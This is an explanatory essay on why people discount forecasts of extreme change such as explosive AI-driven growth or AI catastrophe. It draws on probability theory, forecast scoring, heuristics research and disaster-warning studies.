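# Why People Discount Scenarios of Extreme Change, and How to Argue About Them

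## What it means to discount a scenario of extreme change

An economy that grows by 3% a year is 1.8 times its starting size after 20 years, while one that grows by 30% a year is about 190 times as large. World output is growing at roughly the lower rate. The International Monetary Fund expected 3.1% growth for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Some economists and AI researchers think AI could bring the higher rate within this century. Others expect it to end civilisation. Many people dismiss both forecasts, and judging when they are right to do so requires some psychology, economic history and probability theory.

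### What counts as extreme change

Extreme change is a change in the growth, organisation or survival of civilisation far outside anything in living memory. It includes good outcomes, such as a hundredfold rise in incomes, and catastrophes up to human extinction. Living memory is a short period to compare against. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. Hardly anyone alive in those countries has therefore known another long-run rate.

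Economists have a threshold for the growth part of the definition. Explosive growth means world output growing about ten times as fast as today, and writers on the subject, including Davidson, usually set the threshold at 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds the condition that output in a given year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries. For example, if a war cuts world output from 100 to 60 and output climbs back to 90 the next year, it has grown 50%, but this doesn't count as explosive growth because output is still below its prewar level.

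Growth statistics can fail to show an extreme change. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contrasts two expectations. In a scenario drawn from the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, world growth jumps to 15% in 2027 and to 30% from 2028. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, expects the economy to grow at an ordinary 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Anyone watching only output figures would have no warning of the second outcome. Output figures may also fail to measure a good outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, reports that some of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts doubted whether US output would still be a relevant measure in a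 radically changed world. A few thought that the United States might no longer exist.

### Low probability, refusal and inaction

People can discount a scenario of extreme change by giving it a low probability, by refusing to consider it, or by believing it and carrying on as before. These reactions look much alike from the outside, and critics of disbelief often fail to distinguish them.

The survey just mentioned is an example of giving extreme change a low probability and explaining why. The working paper behind it, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), describes a "rapid" scenario in which AI systems surpass humans in most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The 69 economists in the sample gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Even when they were asked to assume it had come true, their median forecast for US growth in 2050 was 3.5% a year, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%,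 so the top of that range is still far short of explosive growth. They gave reasons, each of which an opponent can answer: electrification and the personal computer took decades to raise productivity, power plants and chip factories are slow to build, populations are ageing, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

The probability that AI brings explosive growth is the probability of sufficiently capable AI multiplied by the probability of explosive growth given such AI, so a forecast can be low because the forecaster doubts either factor. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly over what highly capable systems would do to the economy, and much less over how soon those systems would arrive. Someone who tries to persuade a doubting economist with more evidence of AI progress may therefore be arguing about the wrong factor.

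Refusal to consider a scenario is harder to detect, because a questionnaire can produce it without anyone intending to. Davidson examined a survey in which experts forecast growth up to the year 2100. All of them thought it 90% likely that average growth per person would stay below 5% a year. But the survey's designers had shown them growth data for 1900 to 2000 only and had first asked them about recent American growth. The experts also had no room to comment on outcomes with less than a 10% chance. Their answers are consistent with a 9% probability of explosive growth, but the bell-shaped curves that fit them best imply far less than 1%. Davidson thinks the smaller figure is closer to what the experts believed, which is plausible, but they were never asked about explosive growth. Outside surveys, refusal often takes the form of the absurdity heuristic, which is treating a claim as improbable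 because it sounds strange.

People can believe something without acting on it. In *States of Denial*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001) studied how people live with knowledge of atrocities. Some block out the information, while others accept the facts but ignore what follows from them. In 1990 Cohen began working on a report for the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem about the torture of Palestinian detainees. Officials denied the findings, newspapers reprinted drawings of the methods, and people discussed a taboo subject openly for a while, then fell silent again. The information had sunk in, Cohen writes, "without producing shifts in policy or public opinion". Cohen's cases concern suffering that has already happened and that witnesses have documented. Inaction is weaker evidence of denial when the event is a forecast, because a person who does nothing may doubt the forecast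 or see nothing useful to do.

### When disbelief is a bias

In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A coin is biased if it departs from the even split of a fair coin, and a referee is biased if his calls keep favouring one team. On this definition, disbelief in a scenario of extreme change is not by itself a bias. A critic who calls it one has to name the standard and show a pattern of departures from it.

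A reviewer of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* thinks that Kelly's definition is still too broad. People once believed, on the evidence available to them, that the sun goes round the earth. The reviewer argues that they were wrong but not biased, since a reasonable person fits belief to evidence. Kelly seems to count such cases as bias because they violate a norm of truth. The reviewer's position fits ordinary usage better, and it means that a person can dismiss a true forecast of upheaval without any defect of judgement. But a forecaster whose probabilities for upheaval keep turning out too low ought to raise them, whether or not the fault is called "bias".

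Researchers on judgement use at least three standards to evaluate forecasts: how often the events in question actually happen, the rules of probability, and the consistency of a person's beliefs with one another. They often group these standards using the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's terms "correspondence", for agreement with the facts, and "coherence", for agreement with logic. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, traces how both terms have changed meaning since Hammond introduced them, so naming the specific benchmark is safer. Whether a forecast counts as good depends on which benchmark is used. For example, a weather forecaster in the Sahara who announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of a dry day, every day, obeys the rules of probability but is nearly always wrong.

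Consistency between beliefs is the easiest of these to check in conversation, because it needs no data. Kelly connects many biases with a failure to treat like cases alike. A man might reject a forecast of catastrophe on the grounds that nobody can see fifty years ahead, then plan his pension on fifty years of steady 2% growth. His conclusion about the catastrophe may be correct, but he doesn't apply his reason for it to his own plans. An enthusiast is inconsistent in the same way if he accepts a speculative growth model when it predicts a boom but dismisses it as speculative when it predicts stagnation.

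### How evidence should change a probability

The rules of probability need a few terms, which an example can introduce. Suppose a river has flooded in 3 of the last 60 winters.

- The base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past: here 3 in 60, or 5%.
- The reference class is the set of past cases from which the base rate comes: here all 60 winters, though a resident might prefer to count only those since the town built its dam, and would then get another figure.
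- The prior is the probability given to a claim before considering the evidence in question: a resident who knows only the record starts the winter at 5%.
- The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false: if heavy snow in the hills is four times as common in flood winters as in others, snow has a likelihood ratio of 4.

Bayes' rule combines the last two. Let H be the claim and E the evidence. The probability of H given E equals P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), and the probability of not-H given E equals P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E). Dividing the first expression by the second cancels P(E) and leaves the rule in its odds form:

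**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

A prior of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Heavy snow multiplies the odds by 4 and makes them 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. The resident should take the snow seriously but still expect the river not to flood. The rule requires this disbelief, and it would remain justified even if the river did flood that year.

The odds form also shows the difference between thinking an upheaval unlikely and ruling it out. A person who gives it a 1% chance has prior odds of 1 to 99, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 should raise that chance to about 17%. A person who has ruled it out has prior odds of zero, which stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. It is therefore useful to ask a sceptic what observation would change their estimate, and by how much. The same question is equally useful for a believer who claims certainty, because no evidence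 can lower a probability of 100%.

Extreme change has no tidy record like the river's. Much of the disagreement among economists about explosive growth is over whether the relevant record is the last century or the last ten thousand years.

### Scoring forecasts against what happens

It takes many forecasts to show from observed frequencies that a forecaster's probabilities are wrong. If someone gives an event a 5% chance and it happens, that is only weak evidence of a mistake, because one in twenty such events should happen. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives each of two hundred events a 5% chance, about ten should happen, and forty would show a systematic underestimate.

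A good forecast needs more than calibration. A resident who says "5%" every autumn is well calibrated on that river, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which winter to move the furniture upstairs. The logarithmic score rewards forecasters who can also tell the flood winters from the others. It equals the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is zero if that probability was 100% and falls further below zero the lower the probability was. With natural logarithms, a forecast of upheaval scores as follows.

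| Probability given to the upheaval | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 14% | −1.97 | −0.15 |
| 1% | −4.61 | −0.01 |
| 0% | minus infinity | 0 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but announces q, the expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln (1 − q). Its slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p, where the expected score peaks. The score also penalizes equal errors in either direction equally, so a forecaster who gives 1% to an upheaval that happens loses as much as one who gives 99% to an upheaval that doesn't. Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even, would lose about 0.69 either way. The loss is unlimited for a forecaster who gives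 0% to an event that happens or 100% to one that doesn't.

### Two errors and what they cost

People can be wrong about a forecast of extreme change by missing a real upheaval or by believing in a false one. These are equally serious as errors of judgement, and the logarithmic score penalises both in the same way. But the practical harm from each depends on what the person could have done.

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a share e of the loss L that a disaster would cause. If the disaster has probability p, the precaution pays on average when p × e × L is greater than C, or when p exceeds C / (e × L). For example, if sandbags cost $200 and would prevent a tenth of a $50,000 flood loss, they are worth buying at any probability above 4%. The resident with a prior of 5% should therefore buy them, even while expecting to stay dry. If the sandbags leak and prevent only a hundredth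 of the loss, the threshold rises to 40%, although the probability of a flood is the same.

False beliefs can lose people money, and *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) shows a way to measure how much. The researchers found a group that expected the world to end on 21 May 2011 and offered its members prizes payable before or after that date. Money payable afterwards is worthless to someone who is sure the world will end. Leaving impatience aside, a person who prefers $10 before the date to $1,000 after it must give the world less than a 1% chance of surviving. The believers were sincere, and changing the amounts offered did not shift their beliefs. The world did not end, so they lost whatever later money they had turned down.

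Governments risk both errors at once with AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities advance quickly while evidence about risks comes in slowly, so acting early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. A measure adopted too early may have a low e, and if it becomes entrenched, C recurs every year. The harm from waiting depends on whether anyone can repair the damage afterwards. Extinction is irreversible, whereas a family that leaves home for a flood that never comes can return the next morning. But a false alarm can also be hard to reverse if it leads to a permanent institution. When the predicted change is good, the losses from either error are usually more ordinary, such as investments not made or capital sunk into a boom that does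 not arrive.

Because of these differences, a low probability does not determine what to do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 71.8% of the economists who gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance supported retraining workers to deal with AI's effects. Only 13.7% supported a job guarantee, which is a much larger commitment.

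## Judging a forecast by how strange it sounds

People often refuse to consider a scenario and give no reason except that it sounds strange. The economist Thomas Schelling described how governments do this in his 1962 foreword to *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the surprise attack of December 1941 (the consultancy SKMurphy, 2018, reprints the main passages). "Rarely has a government been more expectant", he wrote, but American planners were busy with the "obvious" Japanese moves and did not hedge against the one Japan chose. He blamed "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility that planners have not seriously considered looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and therefore do not consider it seriously.

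This reasoning is circular and uses no facts about Japan. A planner could have avoided it by asking how Japan would fight if it chose war. Schelling concedes that the attack was a long shot, but so was war with the United States, and once Japan had chosen war, the attack hardly looked reckless. In symbols, P(attack) = P(war) × P(attack | war). American planners already took the possibility of war seriously, so their error was mostly in underestimating P(attack | war). Treating "improbable" as "not worth considering" is a separate mistake, because a small precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely disaster.

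Pearl Harbor is a single case, and it is famous because the strange thing happened. Wohlstetter later observed that most accounts of the attack keep the signals that pointed to it and leave out the noise around them. American planners must have ignored many other odd contingencies that never occurred, and no government could have prepared for them all. Schelling wanted planners to allow for a wider range of dangers, but admitted that the officials who would have to do this are very busy.

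### Resemblance and ease of imagining

Schelling offered no psychological theory for the steps he described, but the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman supplied much of one in the 1970s. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people replace hard questions about probability with easier ones. One such substitution, which they called representativeness, is to ask how closely something resembles the typical member of a class. When people hear about Steve, who is shy and tidy and loves detail, they rank his possible occupations by how well he fits the stereotype of each. They rank librarian high, ignoring the fact that there are far more farmers than librarians.

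An experiment measured this neglect of base rates. Subjects read personality sketches of people supposedly picked at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. The experimenters told some subjects that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told the others the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch describes an engineer should be (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times as high for the subjects who heard that engineers were the majority. But both sets gave nearly the same answers. One sketch, of a man named Dick, contained nothing about his profession, and both sets put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%. When subjects had no sketch at all, they used the base rates correctly.

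A scenario of extreme change resembles nothing in the listener's experience, so someone who judges likelihood by resemblance will think it improbable, no matter how often upheavals have happened.

Another substitute is what Tversky and Kahneman called availability. People judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When they can't remember any examples, they construct some and judge probability by how easy that is. In one experiment, subjects estimated how many committees can be formed from ten people. There are 45 possible committees of two and 45 of eight, because every choice of two members leaves out a group of eight. But pairs are easier to picture than groups of eight, and the median estimates were 70 committees of two and 20 committees of eight, less than half the correct number.

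Unlike the committee problem, the probability of a unique event has no correct answer that anyone can look up. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) suggested in *Availability* that people judge such events by trying to think of stories that lead from the present to the event. If no reasonable story comes to mind, they deem the event impossible or highly unlikely. The paper also suggested that these stories tend to be too simple, with most things staying as they are and few changes affecting one another. That would seriously hinder people in judging extreme change, in which many things change together. Tversky and Kahneman offered these suggestions as speculation and did not test them, but they cited a 1962 field study in which R. W. Kates found that people managing property on flood plains treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about.

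Later experiments support the step from "hard to picture" to "improbable". *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) begins with several studies in which imagining an event made it seem more likely. In one, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. Sherman and colleagues found that with a disease, the effect depended on how easy the disease was to imagine, and that imagining it could also make it seem less likely. The evidence for Schelling's final step, from "improbable" to "not examined", is mostly historical.

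These shortcuts are reasonable because people generally find common things easier to recall and imagine than rare ones. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman describe the heuristics as "usually effective". The practical problem is recognising when they fail.

### When strangeness misleads

Eliezer Yudkowsky took up that problem in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). Under the absurdity heuristic, which he describes as the mirror image of representativeness, an outcome seems less probable the less it resembles what a process normally produces. He suspects people react more strongly when a plan depends on the strange thing. A man who reports seeing a little blue man in the street seems odd, but a man who jumps off a cliff expecting a little blue man to catch him alarms people. The heuristic works for most objects, which do not fall upward, but fails for helium balloons.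 Yudkowsky names three conditions under which to expect such exceptions.

One condition is that somebody knows the underlying laws. A physicist who can calculate how fast a balloon will rise should disregard how odd it looks. Yudkowsky's historical example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who in 1913 faced a fraud charge for selling shares in the Radio Telephone Company. De Forest had said in newspapers that people would be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic within a few years. His accusers held that these "absurd and deliberately misleading statements" had persuaded the public to buy. Engineers sent speech from Virginia to Paris in 1915, so the forecast was right, though that doesn't show the shares were sound. The example fits the condition only loosely, because nobody in 1913 had a calculation as firm as the physicist's. But wireless telegraph signals already crossed the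 ocean, so speech was a smaller step than it sounded.

The heuristic also misleads people who have abstract evidence but set it aside because of how the conclusion sounds. Yudkowsky mentions studies that find no net benefit from additional spending on medicine. People reject these studies because everyone knows that medicine cures, though rejecting them over their methods would not be the same mistake. A comment under the essay, apparently by the economist Robin Hanson, suggests that people set such evidence aside because they distrust abstract reasoning, which is easy to get wrong, and that those who are bad at it distrust it most. This distrust can be sensible, since a listener who cannot check a long argument may have little to go on except the plausibility of its conclusion.

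Finally, a sense of what is normal is useful only while conditions stay similar, and Yudkowsky thinks everyday life changes too much over fifty years for the heuristic to work. Deeper rules, such as physical laws, do last. As far as he knows, no event of the 20th century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. (A commenter replied that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version of the law, which did not count mass as energy.) If a forecast violates a well-tested physical law, that is therefore a much better reason to reject it than its strangeness.

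Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had assumed an answer to the hard question of which surface features of the world persist, and for how long. The objection has merit for economic growth, because the 2% a year that Davidson reports for the most advanced economies is a surface regularity that has lasted for more than a century.

### Is the heuristic worse than ignorance?

Yudkowsky also made the stronger claim that the absurdity heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy" over the last few centuries. A maximum-entropy forecast is one made with no knowledge, such as 50% on a yes-or-no question. If he is right, people would have predicted better by answering 50% every time than by dismissing whatever sounded absurd.

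The logarithmic score makes the claim testable. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to everything that sounds absurd, and a fraction f of those things happen. The average score is then f ln 0.01 + (1 − f) ln 0.99, where closer to zero is better. If 10% of them happen, the average is −0.47. Always saying 10% would score −0.33, the best possible result for a single repeated number, while always saying 50% scores −0.69 whatever happens. The forecaster who says 1% therefore underestimates these events tenfold but still does better than someone who claims no knowledge and says 50%. Always saying 1% scores worse than always saying 50% only if more than about 15% of absurd-sounding things happen.

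That threshold depends on how low a probability the forecaster gives to scenarios that sound absurd. If each gets probability q, the break-even share is ln(2(1 − q)) / ln((1 − q)/q).

| Probability given to everything absurd | Share that must happen before always saying 50% scores better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 5% | 22% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 8% |
| 0% | any at all |

The share of absurd-sounding forecasts that come true is hard to measure, partly because the dismissals people remember are unrepresentative. The closest systematic evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who analysed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts in fields such as political science and economics, according to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*. David Epstein reports in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) that 15% of the events these experts called impossible or nearly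 impossible happened, while more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not.

The match with the 15% in the table is a coincidence and does not vindicate Yudkowsky. As Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock's experts divided their confidence among three outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position. Someone who knew nothing would give each outcome 33%. If every outcome is scored as a yes-or-no question, an expert who meant 1% by "impossible" scores worse than someone who said 33% once about 10% of the dismissed outcomes happen. For an expert who meant 5%, the figure is about 16%. So on these outcomes the experts did worse than someone who knew nothing if they meant 1%, and about as well if they meant 5%. But they were dismissing ordinary political developments, so their record is better evidence of overconfidence than of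 how often outlandish claims come true. *Long range subjective probability*, which reuses some of the data, adds that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts performed.

Outlandish claims probably come true less than 15% of the time, if only because people can invent any number of them. In that case, Yudkowsky's claim is false for yes-or-no questions. Ignorance does not always justify a probability of 50%, either. Someone who has no idea which of a thousand mutually exclusive futures will occur should give each a probability of 0.1%.

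It is easier to defend the weaker claim that strangeness is some evidence against a forecast. The commenter who doubted Yudkowsky's statement later separated two uses of the word "absurd". It can mean that a claim lacks surface plausibility or that its probability is minute, and the first alone doesn't establish the second. Bayes' rule shows how far strangeness should lower a forecast's probability. Suppose that 90% of the forecasts that fail sounded strange at first, as did 30% of those that come true. Strangeness then has a likelihood ratio of one third. A forecast with a prior of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, falls to odds of 1 to 27, which is a probability of about 3.6%. That is a substantial reduction, but other evidence with a likelihood ratio of 27 would bring the forecast back to even odds. A person who treats strangeness as a refutation in effect gives the forecast a probability of zero,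 which no other evidence could raise.

Ignoring strangeness also makes forecasts less accurate. Suppose 10% of strange forecasts come true. Compared with giving each one a 10% probability, giving each one 1% worsens the average logarithmic score (using natural logs) by 0.14, and giving each one 50% worsens it by 0.37.

### When to trust a sense of absurdity

Yudkowsky's essay was partly a reply to Hanson's *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?*, which asked whether people overestimate or underestimate scenarios that are easy to imagine. The question came from a dispute about American politics, in which the columnist Ross Douthat wrote that it was easy to imagine middle-class anxiety defining the next 20 years of debate. Will Wilkinson answered that it is also easy to imagine that the Kaiser won the First World War. Hanson left the question open, but one of his readers gave a useful partial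 answer. Being unable to imagine something is a failed search, so its strength as evidence depends on how thorough the search was. An economist who has spent a month looking for a way output could grow by 30% a year without finding one has some evidence that no such way exists, while someone who has thought about it for two seconds has almost no evidence. The reader added that ease of imagining deserves no more trust than the source of the images, which may be television.

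A listener who hasn't investigated a claim can rely on people who have. Quantum mechanics sounds absurd, but laboratories have tested it, and a layman can rely on those tests. No comparable institution vouches for forecasts of the distant future, so the lack of an endorsement is weaker evidence against a strange forecast than against a strange claim in physics.

The blogger Scott Alexander made fun of Neom, a Saudi project that included a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader objected. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander conceded that his main argument had been that the project was absurd, and that he believes things many people find absurd, such as that AI is dangerous. His defence is that every argument ends in a judgement that something is absurd. If he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the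 Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check the cost of existing Saudi projects, but then he would be assuming that the country has no secret construction technology. At some point he has to stop checking and call the alternative absurd.

Alexander sees no harm in ending a discussion at once if everyone present agrees. He objects when people claim to settle a live dispute but then resort to ridicule. When he was young, a friend recommended a book of supposed proofs of extrasensory perception. He looked for rebuttals, found only mockery, and learned nothing from it.

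The regress means that nobody can do without judgements of absurdity, but Alexander admits that it gives no rule for when to stop. He offers parts of what he calls a mediocre answer. People can track how their predictions turn out, and if a third of the things they give a 1% chance happen, they are stopping too soon. They can look again when someone they trust brings them facts, and occasionally investigate something they feel sure of. They can also ask why a claim has come to their attention. Nobody needs to think hard about whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, but Neom deserves some thought because a government proposes to spend $500 billion on it. A sceptic ought to be able to explain why a government would fund a hopeless plan. Alexander's explanation is that the ruler is grandiose and people are afraid to contradict him, though Alexander says he dislikes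 arguments about motives.

Asking why a claim has attracted attention means estimating a likelihood ratio, or how much more likely people would be to promote the claim if it were true than if it were false. If rulers announce megaprojects whether or not they are feasible, an announcement is weak evidence of feasibility. A forecast of upheaval is also weak evidence when it comes from a company using it to raise money, as is mockery from a critic whose audience enjoys it. Keeping score is the best of Alexander's suggestions, but it works slowly for forecasts that take decades to resolve. A forecaster's record on shorter questions is a guide to their accuracy on long ones only if the skill carries over.

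### Vivid detail and the opposite error

Imagination can also make a scenario too believable. "A and B" can happen only if A happens, so P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). Each detail a writer adds to a story therefore lowers the story's probability or leaves it unchanged. People who judge the combination more probable than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated the fallacy with a description of Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, because she fits the description better.

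Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, but the error persisted when the wording ruled that out. Tversky and Kahneman tried "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When another group chose which statement to bet on for a hypothetical $10, 56% made the same error. The error was less common, at 36%, among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. In *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, Collins quotes a further reply, which describes a version where each subject saw only one of the two statements, in a list with five others. The feminist bank teller again ranked as more probable, even though these subjects had no contrast that could have prompted the misreading.

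Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in forecasts. In April 1982 they asked some students for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked other students about an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. In July they repeated the exercise with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a 0.47% chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension.

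The analysts as a group were inconsistent, but the experiment does not show which estimate was worse. The invasion may have made the longer scenario too persuasive. Or the analysts who heard only about the suspension may have rated it too low because they could not think how it might come about, much as American planners had done with Pearl Harbor. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and establishing that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way of assessing probabilities. The advice is sound, and it applies to anyone who tries to correct Schelling's planners by writing them detailed stories.

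People overrate outcomes that need every step to succeed and underrate outcomes that can come about in many ways, so the structure of a claim gives some indication of which error to expect. In a study by Bar-Hillel that Tversky and Kahneman describe in their 1974 article, most people would rather bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, which has a 50% chance. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance.

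A forecast of extreme change may require several developments to all happen, or only one of many. A forecast that depends on five developments, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, has only a 33% chance of coming true. But if there are a hundred unrelated upheavals, each with a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. So a person can reasonably doubt each upheaval and still expect at least one of them to happen.

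## Why people disbelieve warnings and stay calm together

People often disbelieve warnings even when the disaster is familiar and easy to imagine, such as a flood or a building fire. Disbelief is the usual first response, according to *Warning* (Drabek, 1986), a chapter in the sociologist Thomas Drabek's inventory of several decades of disaster research. People hear an explosion and think a truck has backfired, or feel an earthquake and think it is heavy traffic. Researchers call this normalcy bias, the tendency to underestimate the chance or the effects of a disaster because life has so far been normal.

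Haim Omer and Nahman Alon were reserve officers in the Israeli army's mental health service who coordinated help for victims of the 1991 Gulf War. In *The continuity principle*, Omer and Alon (1994) advised officials to preserve or restore three things at every stage of a disaster: people's ability to function, their sense of their own history, and their ties to one another. They thought two misconceptions worked against this, normalcy bias and the less famous "abnormalcy bias", which means underestimating how well victims can cope. A resident who hears a flood warning and wrongly assumes the river will stay in its banks shows normalcy bias, while an official who delays the warning for fear of a stampede shows abnormalcy bias.

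Officials' fear that warnings will cause panic is mostly unfounded. Jones, Harris and colleagues, in *Military Psychiatry and Disasters*, report that panic is fairly uncommon and arises when people think their way out is about to close. They recommend clear, accurate and repeated warnings. Mileti and Peek (2000) reviewed how the public responds to warnings of nuclear accidents and found that the response depends on a warning's content and how it reaches people.

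### What people do between warning and action

Drabek and a colleague had an unusual chance to measure these responses when Denver flooded in 1965, as Thompson (1986) describes in *Psychological Consequences of Disaster*. A sheriff raised the alarm at 3 p.m., and by 5:30 police cars were driving through the suburbs warning that a 20-foot wall of water was coming and people had 5 to 15 minutes to leave. The water arrived at 8:15 but killed nobody, because about 3,700 families had left. The researchers interviewed 278 of these families and compared their first reactions with the wording of the warning they had heard.

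| Content of the warning | Carried on as before | Tried to confirm it | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods or evacuations in parts of the city | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| A rise in the river's level | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| A flood on its way downstream | 29% | 25% | 46% |
| An instruction to leave | 22% | 18% | 60% |

The more specific the warning, the more people left. The source also mattered, with 60% sceptical when the advice to leave came from the media or friends, but only 22% when it came from the authorities. These results are not from an experiment, so some of the people who heard the most specific warnings may also have lived closest to the river.

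People in Denver had good reason to be sceptical at first. The river had not had a major flood for 100 years, so the prior probability of a flood on any given day was around 1 in 36,500. For a warning to make a flood more likely than not, it had to be more than 36,500 times as likely to occur if a flood was coming as if one wasn't. A police car announcing a wall of water can meet that standard because police almost never do this without cause, but only if the listener is sure the message is genuine. One woman thought the warning was a publicity stunt and asked the officer broadcasting it which theatre was showing it. It took several exchanges to convince her that the warning was real.

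In Kalamazoo, Michigan, sirens sounded about 14 minutes before a tornado struck. Of 263 residents a researcher later interviewed, 48% sought safety, 22% tried to confirm the warning by looking outside or turning on a radio or television, and 18% disregarded it. Thompson calls this response lethargic and says that ignorance cannot explain it, because Michigan had 306 tornadoes between 1953 and 1975. But that is about 13 a year in a large state, and few would have come near any one household. Someone who had heard sirens before had probably never seen a tornado follow.

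The most detailed measurements of how long people wait before evacuating come from the World Trade Center. NIST (2005), the US government's standards institute, interviewed 803 survivors by telephone, chosen at random from people with badges to enter the towers, and more than 225 in person. After the first plane hit the north tower, the median survivor there took 3 minutes to begin evacuating from floors up to the 76th, and 5 minutes from floors 77 to 91, just below the impact. *Federal Investigation of the Evacuation of the World Trade Center* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues) measures the delay from the first attack until a person left their floor. *How to Get Out Alive*, an article in *Time* (Ripley, 2005), reports an average wait of 6 minutes and waits of up to half an hour.

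At least 70% of survivors spoke to other people before trying to leave, and about 1,000 shut down their computers. Elia Zedeño, on the 73rd floor, felt the building lurch and shouted to ask what was happening. She told Ripley she had wanted someone to answer that everything was fine. A colleague screamed at her to get out, but she still walked in circles looking for things to take.

Researchers call the search for confirmation "milling". Kuligowski and Mileti, in *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, found longer delays among people who sought more information and did more to prepare. The searching may not have caused the delay, since people who stay longer also have more time to ask questions. But it is evidence against the idea that these people were denying the danger, because someone who is sure that nothing is wrong has no reason to investigate. People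 on higher floors, who were more likely to encounter smoke and damage, also took longer to leave.

All these figures come from telephone interviews with survivors, so they leave out anyone who waited too long and died. Below the impact floors, though, a few minutes' delay was seldom fatal. The north tower stood for 102 minutes, and NIST estimates that 107 people below the 92nd floor died in its collapse. Minutes mattered far more in the south tower, which the second plane hit 16 minutes after the first plane hit the north tower. By then, about three-quarters of the people above the south tower's 78th floor had got below the impact zone. At around 9:00, three minutes before the plane hit, an announcement had told people to go back to their offices. Anyone who obeyed was trusting the building's managers, and staying inside would have been the right decision in many other skyscraper fires.

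People can also accept that a danger is real for years without acting on it. Thompson reports a 1981 survey of 302 residents of earthquake zones on the American west coast. Of these residents, 96% expected more earthquakes, but only 7.5% had bought insurance or strengthened their homes.

### The claim that 70% of people show normalcy bias

Popular articles often put a number on normalcy bias. Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias* states that about 70% of people in a disaster display it, and lists *Time* among its sources. The figure may come from Ripley's *Time* article, which reports that 70% of World Trade Center survivors talked to others before leaving. More likely, it comes from subtraction. Ripley writes that 10% to 15% of people stay calm and act effectively, and that 15% or less become hysterical, which leaves at least 70%. The 80% in some versions comes from the same kind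 of calculation. The Week's *The last word* describes a "10-80-10" theory by the psychologist John Leach, in which 10% of people cope, 80% are stunned and 10% lose control.

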